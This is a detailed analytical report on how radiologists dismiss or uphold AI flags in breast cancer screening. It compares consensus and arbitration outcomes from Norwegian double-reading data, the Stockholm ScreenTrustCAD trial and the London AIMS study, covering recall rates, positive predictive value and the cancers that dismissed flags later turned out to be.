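# How clinicians override AI in breast screening programs, and what follows

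## How double reading works and where a clinician can overrule the AI

In breast cancer screening, women without symptoms have regular breast X-rays, called mammograms, so that doctors can find cancers early, when treatment is most likely to work. BreastScreen Norway invites women aged 50 to 69 every two years, and England's program invites women from 50 up to the age of 71 every three years. In 2024/25 the English program screened 2.15 million women and found 19,291 cancers, or 9.0 per 1,000 women, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026).

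Early cancers are rare and can be faint, so many European programs use double reading, in which two people read each mammogram and each gives an opinion. AI systems now read mammograms too, and some are at least as accurate as a single radiologist. In most arrangements, clinicians make the final decision and can dismiss a scan that the AI flagged or call back a woman whose scan the AI rated normal. Screening is a good place to measure the benefits and harms of overruling the AI, because programs record each reader's opinion and cancer registries record who was later diagnosed.

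### From the mammogram to a diagnosis

In Norway, two radiologists independently read each woman's screening mammogram and score each breast as 1 (normal), 2 (probably benign), 3 (intermediate suspicion), 4 (probably malignant) or 5 (high suspicion of cancer). If both readers give a 1, she returns to routine screening. If either gives a 2 or higher, they hold a consensus meeting to decide whether to recall her, and a third radiologist joins if they cannot agree. Recall means further imaging and, if the finding still looks suspicious, a biopsy. If the meeting dismisses her case, the program records her as screen-negative, just as it would if both readers had given a 1, and her next appointment is in two years.

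*Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) followed 487,118 Norwegian women through these steps. Out of every 1,000, about 103 were referred to the consensus meeting. Readers at the meeting recalled 41 and dismissed 62. Of the 41 recalled, 6.2 had cancer, so the positive predictive value (PPV) of recall, the share of recalled women who have cancer, was about 15%. Another 1.9 per 1,000 women screened had an interval cancer, one found after a negative screen and before the next was due.

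In England, the official guidance for readers, *Breast screening* (2024), makes double reading mandatory and lets each local service decide when to use arbitration, the British name for the step that settles the final decision. A service may arbitrate when the two readers disagree, when a woman has reported a symptom, or, if its recall rate is too high, when both readers want a recall. The arbitrator can be one experienced third reader or a small panel. Madden Yee reported in *Does double reading improve breast cancer screening?* that, of 33 English centers in one large study, 11 used a third reader and 22 used a consensus process. In *Review of the Evidence on the Use of Arbitration or Consensus*, Hackney, Szczepura and colleagues examined 601 publications, kept 26, and found no clear guidance and little evidence on how best to settle a disagreement.

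That large study, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues' *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018), covered 805,206 women. The first reader wanted to recall 47.6 women per 1,000. Recalling everyone whom either reader picked out would have raised that to 61.9. After arbitration, the rate was 40.8, lower than for the first reader alone. The program found 7,055 cancers, of which only the second reader picked out 627 (8.9%). Those extra cancers were smaller and more often ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to a milk duct, some cases of which would never have harmed the woman. The second reader therefore adds a real benefit, but probably less per cancer than the raw count suggests. In evidence tables prepared for the European Commission's screening guidelines, double reading finds roughly one more cancer per 1,000 women than single reading, six instead of five.

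The English guidance notes that an arbitrator can raise specificity (the share of healthy women who are not recalled) but not sensitivity (the share of cancers caught). Every scan that reaches the arbitrator has already been flagged, and the arbitrator can only uphold or dismiss the flag. Arbitration and consensus cut false alarms, by about a third of all flagged women in the English figures, but they cannot increase the number of cancers found at that screen and may reduce it. Adding AI flags brings more cancers to this step, but the clinicians still decide which women to recall.

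### What the AI produces and the places it can take

Screening software typically scores the whole examination and marks suspicious areas on the image. The scales differ by vendor. Transpara, a commercial system that many European studies use, scores up to 10, and ProFound AI scores from 0 to 100. Each screening program sets a threshold, and a score above it counts as an AI flag.

The threshold affects both how many women without cancer the software flags and how many cancers it misses. Zeng, Houssami and colleagues (2024), in *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, pooled retrospective studies of Transpara at different thresholds. At a threshold of 3, the software flagged about 718 women without cancer and missed 0.2 cancers per 1,000 examinations. At 9, it flagged 108 women without cancer and missed 1.2 cancers. In one Norwegian dataset of 122,969 examinations,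 the software caught 745 of 957 cancers at a threshold of 9 but also flagged 11,638 scans from women without cancer, so about one in 17 flagged women had cancer.

Norway recalls 41 of every 1,000 women screened. If an AI flags more than 100 per 1,000, clinicians must dismiss most of its flags unless the program recalls more than twice as many women. The override rate, the share of AI flags that did not lead to recall, therefore depends heavily on the threshold for flagging, and a high rate is not by itself evidence that clinicians distrust the AI.

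Where a clinician can step in depends on the job the program gives the AI:

- **Replacing a reader.** The AI stands in for one of the two people, and its flag sends a scan to consensus or arbitration just as a radiologist's would. The override happens at that meeting.
- **Adding a reader.** Two people read as before and the AI makes a third. The Swiss program "donna" works this way. It sends every scan scoring 55 or more on ProFound AI to its consensus conference, a threshold it chose so that the conference would discuss at most 15% of all cases.
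- **Warning after a reading.** A radiologist calls a scan normal, and only then does the software show an alert. The radiologist can reopen the scan or confirm the first verdict, alone and on the spot.
- **Triage.** The score decides how many people read the scan. A low score may mean one reader instead of two, and that reader can still recall the woman. It may also mean no reader at all, and then nobody is there to disagree. In a Danish simulation that Zeng and colleagues reviewed, scans scoring under 5 had no human reader and those above 9.989 went straight to recall, so the radiologists' judgement counted only in between.

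Timing also matters because a reader who sees the AI's score before forming an opinion is exposed to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. Clinicians at a consensus meeting, by contrast, usually know that a reader or the AI has already flagged the case.

### The two directions of override

An override is a clinician's decision that goes against the AI's output. A clinician can dismiss a scan the AI flagged, which either spares a healthy woman a recall or misses a cancer. A clinician can also recall a woman whose scan the AI rated normal, which either finds a cancer the software missed or adds a false alarm. The clearest test of clinicians' power to dismiss AI flags is a scan that only the AI flagged, because when a radiologist has flagged it too, clinicians who dismiss it at a meeting are also overruling a colleague.

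The numbers in this example are invented but realistic in size. A program screens 10,000 women, and the true number of cancers in each group is known.

| | Clinicians recall | Clinicians do not recall |
|---|---|---|
| **AI flag** | 300 women, 60 with cancer | 700 women, 8 with cancer |
| **No AI flag** | 100 women, 4 with cancer | 8,900 women, 12 with cancer |

The clinicians dismissed 700 of 1,000 AI flags, an override rate of 70%. They were right about 692 of those 700 women, or 99%, but they dismissed 8 of the 68 cancers the AI had flagged, or 12%. Both percentages describe the same decisions, so reporting only one can make the radiologists look better or worse. The clinicians also recalled 100 women the AI had not flagged and found 4 cancers among them.

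If the program had recalled every woman the AI flagged and nobody else, it would have recalled 1,000 women and found 68 cancers. With the clinicians' overrides, it recalled 400 women and found 64 cancers, a net reduction of 600 recalls and four cancers found. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many worried women and needless biopsies a society will accept for one more cancer found early, which the table can't settle. If a program never states what it will accept, the clinicians at each meeting have to apply their own standard.

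### How anyone knows whether an override was right

No real program can fill in the whole table, because women whom the clinicians dismiss get no further tests. Recalled women get their answer within weeks, from further imaging or a biopsy. Clinicians learn that a dismissal was a mistake only when the woman develops an interval cancer or when radiologists find cancer at her next screen, two years later in Norway and three in England.

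The PPV cannot show how many cancers clinicians miss when they dismiss AI flags, because it counts only the women they recall. In the example, 60 of the 300 recalled women with an AI flag had cancer, a PPV of 20%. If the 700 dismissed women had cancer at the same rate, the clinicians would have missed 140 cancers. They missed 8, but the PPV would still be 20% if they had missed 0 or 80. Clinicians recall the scans that look worst to them, so cancer should be less common among the women they dismiss, but the PPV cannot show how much less common. A meeting that recalled only the most obvious cases would have a high PPV and miss many cancers.

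Norwegian consensus meetings recalled 8,810 women whom only one of the two readers had flagged, and 697 of them (7.9%) had cancer. The meetings dismissed another 27,008 such women. The shortcut of applying the same 7.9% rate to them gives an estimate of more than 2,100 cancers, but Martiniussen and colleagues counted 340 (1.3%) over the next two years.

Not all of those 340 are mistakes. Some cancers grow fast enough to appear between two screens, and some do not show on a mammogram. Radiologists go back to the earlier images to judge whether there was anything to see. Houssami and Hunter (2017) reviewed such exercises in *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* and concluded that readers had missed only about 20–25% of interval cancers, and that most had not been visible at the screen. In a Dutch series of 800 interval cancers, reviewers judged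 that more had been missed among those diagnosed in the first year after screening (31%) than among those diagnosed in the second (19%).

Hindsight biases these reviews, because a radiologist who knows that a cancer followed will look harder for it. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, tried to limit this bias by mixing 90 normal mammograms with the interval cancers they gave to three radiologists. The radiologists classed 37 of the 119 interval cancers from the Swiss program (31%) as potentially missed and saw nothing worth pursuing in the other 82.

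A later cancer may also be in a different place from the spot the AI marked. For example, the AI might mark a harmless spot in the right breast, the meeting might dismiss it, and a tumor might appear in the left breast a year later. A simple count would treat the AI's flag as correct and the clinicians' dismissal as wrong. Subelack and colleagues could not rule this out because they did not have the locations of the later cancers to compare with the AI's marks. The Norwegian study has the same weakness because it counted by woman, not by breast.

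Two of the six accuracy studies in Zeng and colleagues' review counted only cancers that the original screening had found, so an AI that flagged a cancer both radiologists had missed would be marked as raising a false alarm. Recalling a woman for more tests does not always settle whether she has cancer, either. Of the 119 Swiss women with interval cancers, 16 had further tests after the original screen, including biopsies for some, and doctors found no cancer.

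### How well consensus worked before AI

Radiologists disagreed about many cancers long before AI was introduced. In the Norwegian data, one of the two radiologists had scored 697 of the 3,024 cancers found at screening (23%) as 1, normal. An earlier study of the same program, Hofvind, Geller and colleagues' *Screening-detected breast cancers* (2009), covered more than a million examinations and found almost the same share, 23.6%. The program found these cancers only because the other radiologist was suspicious and those at the meeting agreed.

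Norwegian meetings dismissed 75% of cases that only one reader had flagged, compared with 23% of those that both had flagged. These decisions were mostly sound, as the gap between 7.9% and 1.3% shows. But compared with women whom both readers had scored as normal, the dismissed women had 2.4 times the odds of an interval cancer and 2.8 times the odds of a cancer at the next screening round, after adjustment for age and whether it was a first screen. About 13% of all interval cancers occurred in women whose images a meeting had discussed and dismissed.

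Among women whom both readers had cleared, about 5.5 per 1,000 had a cancer by the end of the next screening round. At that rate, about 150 of the 340 cancers among women flagged by one reader but dismissed at consensus would have turned up anyway. The remaining 190 or so are a rough estimate of the cancers the consensus meetings missed, compared with the 697 they caught. The estimate could be too high, because women with odd-looking scans may be more likely to develop new cancers, or too low, because the comparison group includes cancers that both readers overlooked. Recalling all the dismissed women to catch these cancers would have raised Norway's recall rate from 4.1% to 9.6%. Martiniussen and colleagues instead suggest an additional screen after one year for women dismissed at consensus, and raise the possibility of using AI in the meeting itself.

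Results from Ireland look better, though the follow-up was less complete. AuntMinnie's *Should U.S. radiologists double read mammograms?* describes a five-year review by Nuala Healy and colleagues of 187,333 screenings at one Dublin center, where three to five radiologists met to discuss disagreements. They discussed only 1.3% of screenings, compared with 7.4% in Norway, partly because an Irish reader has to want a referral before a case counts as disputed, while in Norway "probably benign" is enough. The Irish radiologists sent 60% of the disputed cases back to routine screening. Radiology Business' *More proof that US radiologists must abandon the ‘single-reader paradigm’* reports 108 cancers among the women they recalled. Among 1,285 women who came back for the next round, it reports 12 cancers at the disputed site, a count that avoids the problem of location. The review found eight interval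 cancers, but its records of them were poor, so the true number may well be higher.

A smaller British audit, *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration* (Robinson and Johnston, 2024), fits the pattern. It reviewed 815 women whose cases one unit discussed over two years. The unit recalled 38% of them and found 40 cancers. Across these three programs, clinicians were already turning down between three in five and three in four of the cases on which two human readers disagreed, so a similar override rate for AI-only flags would not be unusual.

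The Swiss review shows where more AI flags might not help. Of the 119 interval cancers, 31 (26%) had gone to a consensus conference at the original screen, in a program that usually discusses around 10% of its cases. The radiologists investigated 16 of these women further without finding the cancer and sent the other 15 back to routine screening. When Subelack and colleagues ran the AI on the old images at the program's threshold of 55, it flagged 27 of the 119, and the conference had already discussed about half of those. For these women, a flag would only have sent the same images back to the conference with an AI score attached.

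## Stockholm: how consensus meetings treated AI flags in the ScreenTrustCAD trial

The ScreenTrustCAD trial (CAD is short for computer-aided detection) used an AI on women attending screening at Capio St Göran Hospital in Stockholm, so it could show what consensus meetings decided about new AI flags. The Swiss review could not show this because it ran an AI on old mammograms. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reported the trial's results for 55,581 women aged 40 to 74 who attended between April 2021 and June 2022. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and so did Insight MMG, an AI made by the South Korean company Lunit. If any of the three flagged a woman, two radiologists discussed her case at a consensus meeting and decided whether to recall her.

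### What the meeting could see

During the first readings, neither radiologist knew what the other had concluded or saw the AI's output. The two radiologists at the consensus meeting, who were not necessarily the first readers, saw the AI's score for the examination, an outline and a score for each area it had marked, and the woman's medical history. They also knew which colleagues had flagged her, so when only the AI had flagged a woman, they knew that two radiologists had already read her images as normal.

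All 11 of the hospital's breast radiologists, who had a median of 17 years' experience, took part. Karin Dembrower, who led the study, was one of them and trained the others to interpret the AI's scores. Lunit reimbursed the hospital's costs.

Before the trial began, the researchers used 6,625 older examinations to set the AI's threshold. They chose the score (53.4) at which the AI and one radiologist together would find 2% more cancers than two radiologists. At that threshold, the AI flagged 3,162 women in the trial, or 57 per 1,000, while the two radiologists between them flagged 74 per 1,000. The AI was much more selective than the versions in the last section that flagged over 100 per 1,000, so the meetings did not have to dismiss most of its flags to keep recalls at a normal level.

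### Results for each combination of readers

Because all three readers assessed the same women, the researchers could count how many flags, recalls and cancers each combination would have produced.

| First readers | Women flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found | PPV of recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 | 15.3% |
| AI and one radiologist | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 | 16.8% |
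| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 | 28.6% |
| AI and two radiologists | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 | 15.7% |

The trial mainly tested whether the AI could replace one radiologist without reducing the number of cancers found by more than 15%. The AI and one radiologist easily met this standard. They found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (95% confidence interval from no difference to 9% more), and 4% fewer women were recalled. Adding the AI to both radiologists increased the number of cancers found by 19 (8%), but it also increased recalls by 87 (5%) and gave the consensus meeting 46% more cases to discuss.

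Replacing a radiologist with the AI produced 868 more flags but 73 fewer recalls, because the consensus meeting dismissed a larger share of the AI's flags. The counts come from subtracting one row of the table from another. Without the second radiologist, the program loses the 1,030 flags that only that radiologist raised, of which 160 led to recalls and 8 to cancer diagnoses. It gains 1,898 flags that only the AI raised, of which 87 led to recalls and 19 to cancer diagnoses. The meeting thus dismissed 84% of the second radiologist's lone flags and 95% of the AI's. If it had recalled the AI's lone flags at the same rate as the radiologist's, total recalls would have risen by about 8% instead of falling by 4%. The trial's lower recall rate therefore depended on radiologists overriding the AI very often.

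The row for the AI alone counts women whom the AI flagged and the consensus meeting then chose to recall, so the AI never recalled women by itself. Clinicians dismissed 2,301 of its 3,162 flags, an override rate of 73%. The meeting also knew what two radiologists had thought of each case, and at least one of them had flagged 227 of the 246 cancers in that row. A hospital that used the AI as its only first reader would lose that information. We can't tell from the trial whether its meetings would dismiss more of the cancers, because no colleague had backed the flag, or fewer, because no colleague had called the scan normal.

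### Recalls and cancers by who raised the flag

Two years later, the same team studied the consensus meetings in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025), grouping the flagged women by which readers, human or AI, had flagged them. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

| Who flagged the woman | Flags | Recalled | Cancers found | PPV of recall | Cancers per 1,000 flags |
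|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% | 10 |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% | 5 |
| Two radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% | 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25% | 97 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34.2% | 283 |

The consensus meeting dismissed 1,800 of the 1,886 AI-only flags, an override rate of 95%. It was also strict with flags that only one radiologist had raised, dismissing 86% of them. In Norway, meetings without AI had dismissed 75% of the cases that only one reader flagged.

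In each of the first two rows, only one of the three readers had flagged the woman. The consensus meeting was three times as likely to recall her when that reader was a radiologist as when it was the AI. Among women flagged by two readers, the meeting recalled 57% if both readers were radiologists and 39% if one was the AI.

Among recalled cases, cancer was found 6.5 times as often after an AI-only flag as after a flag from one radiologist alone (22% against 3.4%). Among all flagged cases, it was found about twice as often (19 of 1,886 against 9 of 1,858). The ratios differ because the consensus meeting recalled AI-only cases only about a third as often. The two groups had only 28 cancers between them, so the twofold difference could be due to chance. A 95% confidence interval for that ratio, calculated from the counts, runs from just under 1 to about 4.6.

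Capio S:t Göran hospital announced that the share of cancers found rose almost tenfold once the AI was involved. That figure compares the 25% PPV for the AI and one radiologist with the 2.5% for two radiologists. Using flags as the denominator is less flattering and gives about a sevenfold difference, which is still large and, with 61 cancers against 9, very unlikely to be chance.

The flags in the five groups add up to 5,489, as the 2025 abstract states, but the recalls add up to 1,353 and the abstract gives 1,348. A difference of five is too small to affect any of these comparisons. The two papers differ more from each other. The later one covers 54,991 women, 590 fewer than the first, and its groups contain 235 cancers instead of 269. It also has 513 fewer flagged women, so most of the women left out had been flagged. Random gaps in the records would not produce that pattern, and the abstract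 does not explain why these women were left out.

The missing women hardly affect the AI-only group. The 2023 figures imply 1,898 AI-only flags, 87 recalls and 19 cancers, almost exactly the later numbers. The groups that radiologists had flagged shrank more. Among women flagged by one or both radiologists but not by the AI, recalls fell from 855 to 623 and cancers from 23 to 18, so the PPV is just under 3% in both papers.

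### Did the radiologists trust the AI too little?

Many readers took the 2025 results as proof that radiologists' distrust of AI was misplaced. The radiologist Lars Grimm titled an accompanying editorial *Radiologists Were Wrong to Mistrust the Machines* (Grimm, 2025). Lunit (2025) announced a "trust gap", and Murphy reported in *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* that radiologists were up to three times more likely to trust a human opinion than the AI's.

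According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the researchers wrote of a "differential reliance" on the AI and on colleagues, which might lead programs to underestimate the AI's benefits. They added that the lower recall rate for scans that only the AI flagged might have nothing to do with mistrust, because the signs on those scans may be less obvious to a radiologist.

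The high PPV can't settle this, because recalling only the most suspicious cases raises PPV by itself. If the meeting had recalled 14.2% of the AI-only flags, it would have recalled about 267 women instead of 86. Even if none of the extra 181 had cancer, the PPV would have been 7%, still twice that for lone radiologist flags. So strictness can explain much of the gap, but probably not all of it.

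That still does not show that the meeting dismissed the wrong women, which depends on how many of the other 1,800 had cancer.

Roughly 62 of the 1,800 women whose AI-only flags the meeting dismissed, or 3.4%, would need to have had cancer for recalling them to be as worthwhile as recalling the women whom the meeting did recall after a lone radiologist's flag. If screening catches 70% of cancers, as the trial's planners assumed, all three readers and the meeting together missed about 115 cancers among all 55,581 women. It is unlikely that more than half of those were in this small group. If the dismissed women resembled those whom Norwegian meetings dismissed after a single reader's flag, about 23 would have a cancer diagnosed within two years, compared with about ten expected among the same number of women whom nobody had flagged.

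The meeting was probably right to dismiss most AI-only flags, but it may have recalled too few by stopping at 86. Recalling another one or two hundred with the highest scores might have found several more cancers, at a PPV no worse than the meeting already accepted from radiologists.

The 19 cancers that the meeting found in this group suggest that the AI's marks deserved attention. In every case the AI had marked the place where the biopsy found the cancer. The 2023 figures imply that 11 of the 19 were invasive and that five were either larger than 2 cm or had spread to the lymph nodes, so not all of them were small or harmless. One was a 9 mm tumor in a 55-year-old woman, which the AI had scored at 73 and which had already spread to her lymph nodes. Another was a 6 mm tumor in a 49-year-old woman whose score of 54 was barely above the threshold, so a rule of recalling only the top scores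 would have missed her.

Dembrower and colleagues suspected in their first paper that the meeting was "nudged towards a negative decision" by knowing that two colleagues had seen nothing. This could be rational, because two experienced radiologists calling a scan normal is evidence that it is normal. The AI calling a scan normal is also evidence, but the meeting seems to have given it much less weight.

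The clearest sign is in the groups where two readers agreed. Cancer was found in 97 per 1,000 women flagged by the AI and one radiologist, against 14 per 1,000 flagged by two radiologists, yet the meeting recalled a smaller share of the first group. Undiscovered cancers are unlikely to reverse the difference in cancer rates. For the rates to be equal, about 52 of the 269 women whom two radiologists flagged but the meeting dismissed would need to have had cancer, even if the meeting missed none in the other group. That is nearly one in five, higher than the PPV among the women whom two radiologists would have recalled in the whole trial.

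In all, the meeting recalled 623 women whom the AI had rated normal and found cancer in 18 of them, or about 34 false alarms for each cancer. These recalls also overrode the AI, and their results are known, unlike those of the AI flags it dismissed. The evidence that the meeting relied too heavily on radiologists' flags is therefore stronger than the evidence that it wrongly dismissed the AI's.

Some of the 623 recalls may have been for reasons that were not visible in the images. For example, a lump that a woman reports at her screening appointment is a good reason to recall her whatever the mammogram looks like. The researchers wrote that any program using the AI as its only reader would first have to take account of symptoms and earlier mammograms. A program that always followed the AI when it rated a scan normal would have missed 18 cancers, nearly as many as the AI-only flags added.

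### The missing follow-up

The next step is to count the cancers that later appeared in women whom the meeting dismissed. Dembrower and colleagues planned this from the start, with 23 months of follow-up to cover interval cancers that any reader had flagged and the meeting had dismissed. Follow-up ended in May 2024 for the last women screened. The 2025 paper still described the analysis as future work, and the results do not appear to have been published by early December 2026.

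The most useful comparison would be of later cancers among the 1,800 women dismissed after an AI-only flag and the 1,595 dismissed after a lone radiologist's flag. If many more of the first group developed cancer at the spot the AI had marked, radiologists at the meeting held the AI to a stricter standard, and this harmed women. If the rates were similar, they applied roughly the same standard, and the high PPV for AI-only flags came from a few convincing cases among many weak ones. Reviewing radiologists would also need to exclude cancers that nobody could have seen on the original images, even with the AI's outline.

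The follow-up cannot show whether replacing a radiologist with the AI reduces interval cancers, because every woman in the trial had all three readers and no separate group was screened by only the AI and one radiologist. MRI is a more direct way to check for cancers that a mammogram hides. A related trial, ScreenTrustMRI, offered it to women with negative mammograms whom an AI rated as high-risk. Hall (2026) reports encouraging results from that trial in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*.

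### What the hospital did next

Capio St Göran signed a contract with Lunit in May 2023 without waiting for the follow-up, and the new system went live that June, according to Nicholls in *One AI, one radiologist*. One radiologist and the AI now read each mammogram independently. The hospital said that at least two radiologists discuss every flagged case and that the AI makes no decisions. It therefore replaced one reader with AI but still lets radiologists dismiss the AI's flags, as they did with 95% of AI-only flags in the trial.

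Imaging Technology News (2024) carried Lunit's figures for the first nine months of routine use, July 2023 to March 2024, compared with the same months of 2018–2019:

| | Two radiologists, 2018–2019 | AI and one radiologist, 2023–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall rate | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| PPV of recall | 16.9% | 22.1% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 4.8 | 5.5 |

Reading time fell by more than 36%. Nicholls reported a later talk in which Dembrower gave a larger fall in recalls (26%) and a 12.2% rise in cancers found.

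These results point the same way as the trial's, but they are weaker evidence because the two periods are five years apart and other things changed besides the AI. For example, the hospital's report on 2023, Capio S:t Göran's *Mammografimottagningen*, lists shortening the queues for screening among that year's priorities. Women who have waited longer since their last mammogram have had more time to develop a cancer, so a backlog could raise the number of cancers found without any improvement in reading.

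The figures also leave out how many AI flags radiologists now dismiss at the meetings. The override rate may well have changed, because radiologists discussing an AI-only flag now know that one colleague called the scan normal, whereas in the trial two always had. They have also had several years to see which of the AI's flags turn out to be cancer. Dembrower said in her talk that the radiologist remains "the lead and the decision maker", though Nicholls reports that interest at the hospital is shifting to using the AI as the only first reader.

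## London: arbitration pairs and the 93 cancers they overruled

The Stockholm researchers have not yet reported how many women developed cancer after the consensus meeting dismissed their AI flags. Researchers in England could count such cancers immediately because they used old mammograms from women whose later diagnoses they already knew. Their project, Artificial Intelligence in Mammography Screening (AIMS), tested an AI made by Google. Google staff co-wrote the project's two papers, which came out in March 2026. One paper compares the AI with individual readers, and the other tests what happens to its flags at arbitration.

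### The AI against the first reader

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested the AI on mammograms from 115,973 women at five English screening services, most of them screened in 2015 or 2016. Within 39 months, long enough to include the next screening round, doctors diagnosed 2,001 cancers in these women: 876 that the services found at the original screen, 336 interval cancers and 789 next-round cancers.

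The AI flagged 54.1% of the 2,001 cancers, and the first reader flagged 43.7%. Both figures look low because more than half of the cancers were found only later. The AI also raised slightly more false alarms, with a specificity of 94.3% against the first reader's 95.2%. It did best with women attending for the first time, who have no earlier mammogram for comparison. It flagged 7.1% of these women, while first readers wanted to recall 11.8% and flagged slightly fewer cancers.

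The AI flagged 25.0% of the interval cancers. Some of these flags could be coincidental, because a flag applies to the whole examination rather than to a specific spot. The AI flagged 5.7% of women without cancer, so by chance alone it would flag about one in 18 of the women who later developed cancer. Kelly and colleagues therefore checked where the AI had put its marks. Among the interval cancers it flagged, 88.0% of the marks were in the correct breast, but only 58.1% were on the cancer itself. For next-round cancers, the latter figure was 53.1%.

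Kelly and colleagues estimated that replacing the second reader with the AI would increase cancer detection by 18–20%. They counted every cancer that would go straight to recall or reach arbitration, which assumes that arbitrators would not dismiss any of them.

### A threshold that no longer fitted

The same team also ran the AI on new mammograms as they came in, at 12 sites belonging to two London services, between November 2023 and February 2024. Readers never saw its output, so it could not affect any of the 9,266 women. Using a threshold the researchers had set on mammograms from 2016, the AI flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while first readers wanted to recall 3.8% and 5.3%.

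After about two weeks the researchers raised the threshold, and the share of women the AI flagged fell to 6.7% at one service and 10.0% at the other. They wanted that share to be within two percentage points of the first reader's recall rate, which was by then 4.7% at both services, so the second service still missed the target by more than three points.

The AI was as good as before at ranking scans from least to most suspicious, but more scans now scored above the old threshold. New equipment was one likely cause. Even in the older images, the AI flagged 10.9% of women scanned on a newer model of X-ray machine, compared with 6.3% of those scanned on its predecessor. The mix of women had also changed. The flag rate varied so much from week to week that a shift was hard to spot. If the services had started using the AI with the 2016 threshold, arbitrators would have received nearly twice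 as many AI flags as the older images suggested, and the great majority would have been false. The arbitrators might well have got into the habit of dismissing the AI's flags.

### How the arbitration study worked

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, asked clinicians to arbitrate old cases from the two London services. They started with 50,000 women and excluded 4,354 whose scans the AI could not process, for example because of breast implants, and 44 with unclear records, leaving 45,602.

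The researchers assessed each woman's case in two ways. In the human arm, they used the first and second readers' original opinions. In the AI arm, they kept the first reader's opinion and replaced the second reader's with the AI's. If the center's rules then called for arbitration, a pair of readers looked at the case afresh and decided together whether to recall the woman.

One center arbitrates only when the two readers disagree about whether to recall a woman. The other arbitrates every case that either reader wants to recall, even when both agree. Under these rules, 3,449 cases went to arbitration in the human arm and 5,283 in the AI arm, for a total of 8,732.

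Eighteen radiologists and four consultant radiographers took part. They averaged 13.5 years' experience, but only one had used AI before. Google trained them with a ten-minute video and 100 example cases that showed the AI's decision and whether the woman had cancer. For each case, a pair first looked at the current mammogram and any from the previous round. They then saw the first reader's opinion and, in the AI arm, the boxes the AI had drawn around suspicious areas. The boxes had no scores, so a spot just over the threshold looked the same as one the AI rated as almost certainly cancer.

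The readers' decisions in the study didn't affect patients' care, so they may have recalled women more or less readily than they would in a clinic. To allow for this, Warren and colleagues had the same readers arbitrate the human arm again instead of using the clinics' original decisions. They also kept cancers about as rare as in real screening, whereas many reading experiments add extra ones. Of the 8,732 arbitrations, 584 involved a woman with cancer.

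### What arbitration removed

In this table, "before" counts a woman as recalled if either of her two readers, human or AI, flagged her. "After" counts only women whose recall went ahead.

| | Number of women | Human arm, before | Human arm, after | AI arm, before | AI arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected cancers recalled | 352 | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers recalled | 136 | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
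| Next-round cancers recalled | 235 | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| All cancers recalled | 723 | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| Specificity | 44,879 | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

The 100% in the first row is true by definition, because a cancer counts as screen-detected only if the original readers' decision led to its diagnosis.

Before arbitration, the AI arm flagged 124 of the interval and next-round cancers, and the human arm flagged 51. After arbitration, the figures were 31 and 21, so the AI arm's lead shrank from 73 cancers to 10.

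The pairs dismissed these cancers while removing false alarms. The AI arm began with about 5,300 flagged women who did not have cancer, around 1,400 more than the human arm. Arbitration cut that number to about 1,400, roughly 150 fewer than the human arm ended with. The pairs dismissed nearly three-quarters of the false alarms, which raised specificity from 88.2% to 96.8%, but they also dismissed three-quarters of the early cancers.

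The two arms performed about equally well. The AI arm recalled 356 women with cancer and the human arm 347, with overall recall rates of 3.9% and 4.2%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the AI arm easily passed the study's main test, which was to be no more than five percentage points worse on sensitivity or specificity. Kelly and colleagues had projected a gain of 18–20%, but the actual gain was less than 3%. Digital Health's headline, *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer* (2026), is therefore right about the AI as a single reader but does not describe what patients would have gained.

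### Which AI flags the pairs overruled

The pairs overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer: 13 with screen-detected cancers, 28 with interval cancers and 52 with next-round cancers. They also overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 flags on women without cancer. For the number of cancers the AI flagged, the paper gives only rounded percentages, so the figures marked "about" are calculated from those.

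| Women the AI flagged | AI flags | Overruled | Share overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cancer within 39 months | 3,124 | 2,307 | 74% |
| Interval or next-round cancer | about 105 | 80 | about 76% |
| Screen-detected cancer | about 332 | 13 | about 4% |

Overall, the pairs dismissed 2,400 of about 3,560 AI flags (67%), close to the 73% override rate in Stockholm. They were right in 96% of these dismissals, but the cancers they dismissed made up about a fifth of all those the AI had flagged.

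The pairs almost always kept the cancers that the clinics had originally found. They dismissed the cancers that the clinics had not found as often as they dismissed false alarms, so they did no better than chance at picking these out from the AI's flags. This may be partly because they could see the first reader's opinion. That reader had usually flagged the cancers the clinics found and called the others normal, so a pair who simply sided with the first reader would have produced a similar pattern.

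The AI's flags contained information that the pairs failed to use. Of the 2,400 women the AI flagged but the pairs did not recall, 3.3% had an interval or next-round cancer, compared with 0.8% of all the women in the study. But recalling all 2,400 would have meant about 25 false alarms for each cancer, compared with the program's existing four.

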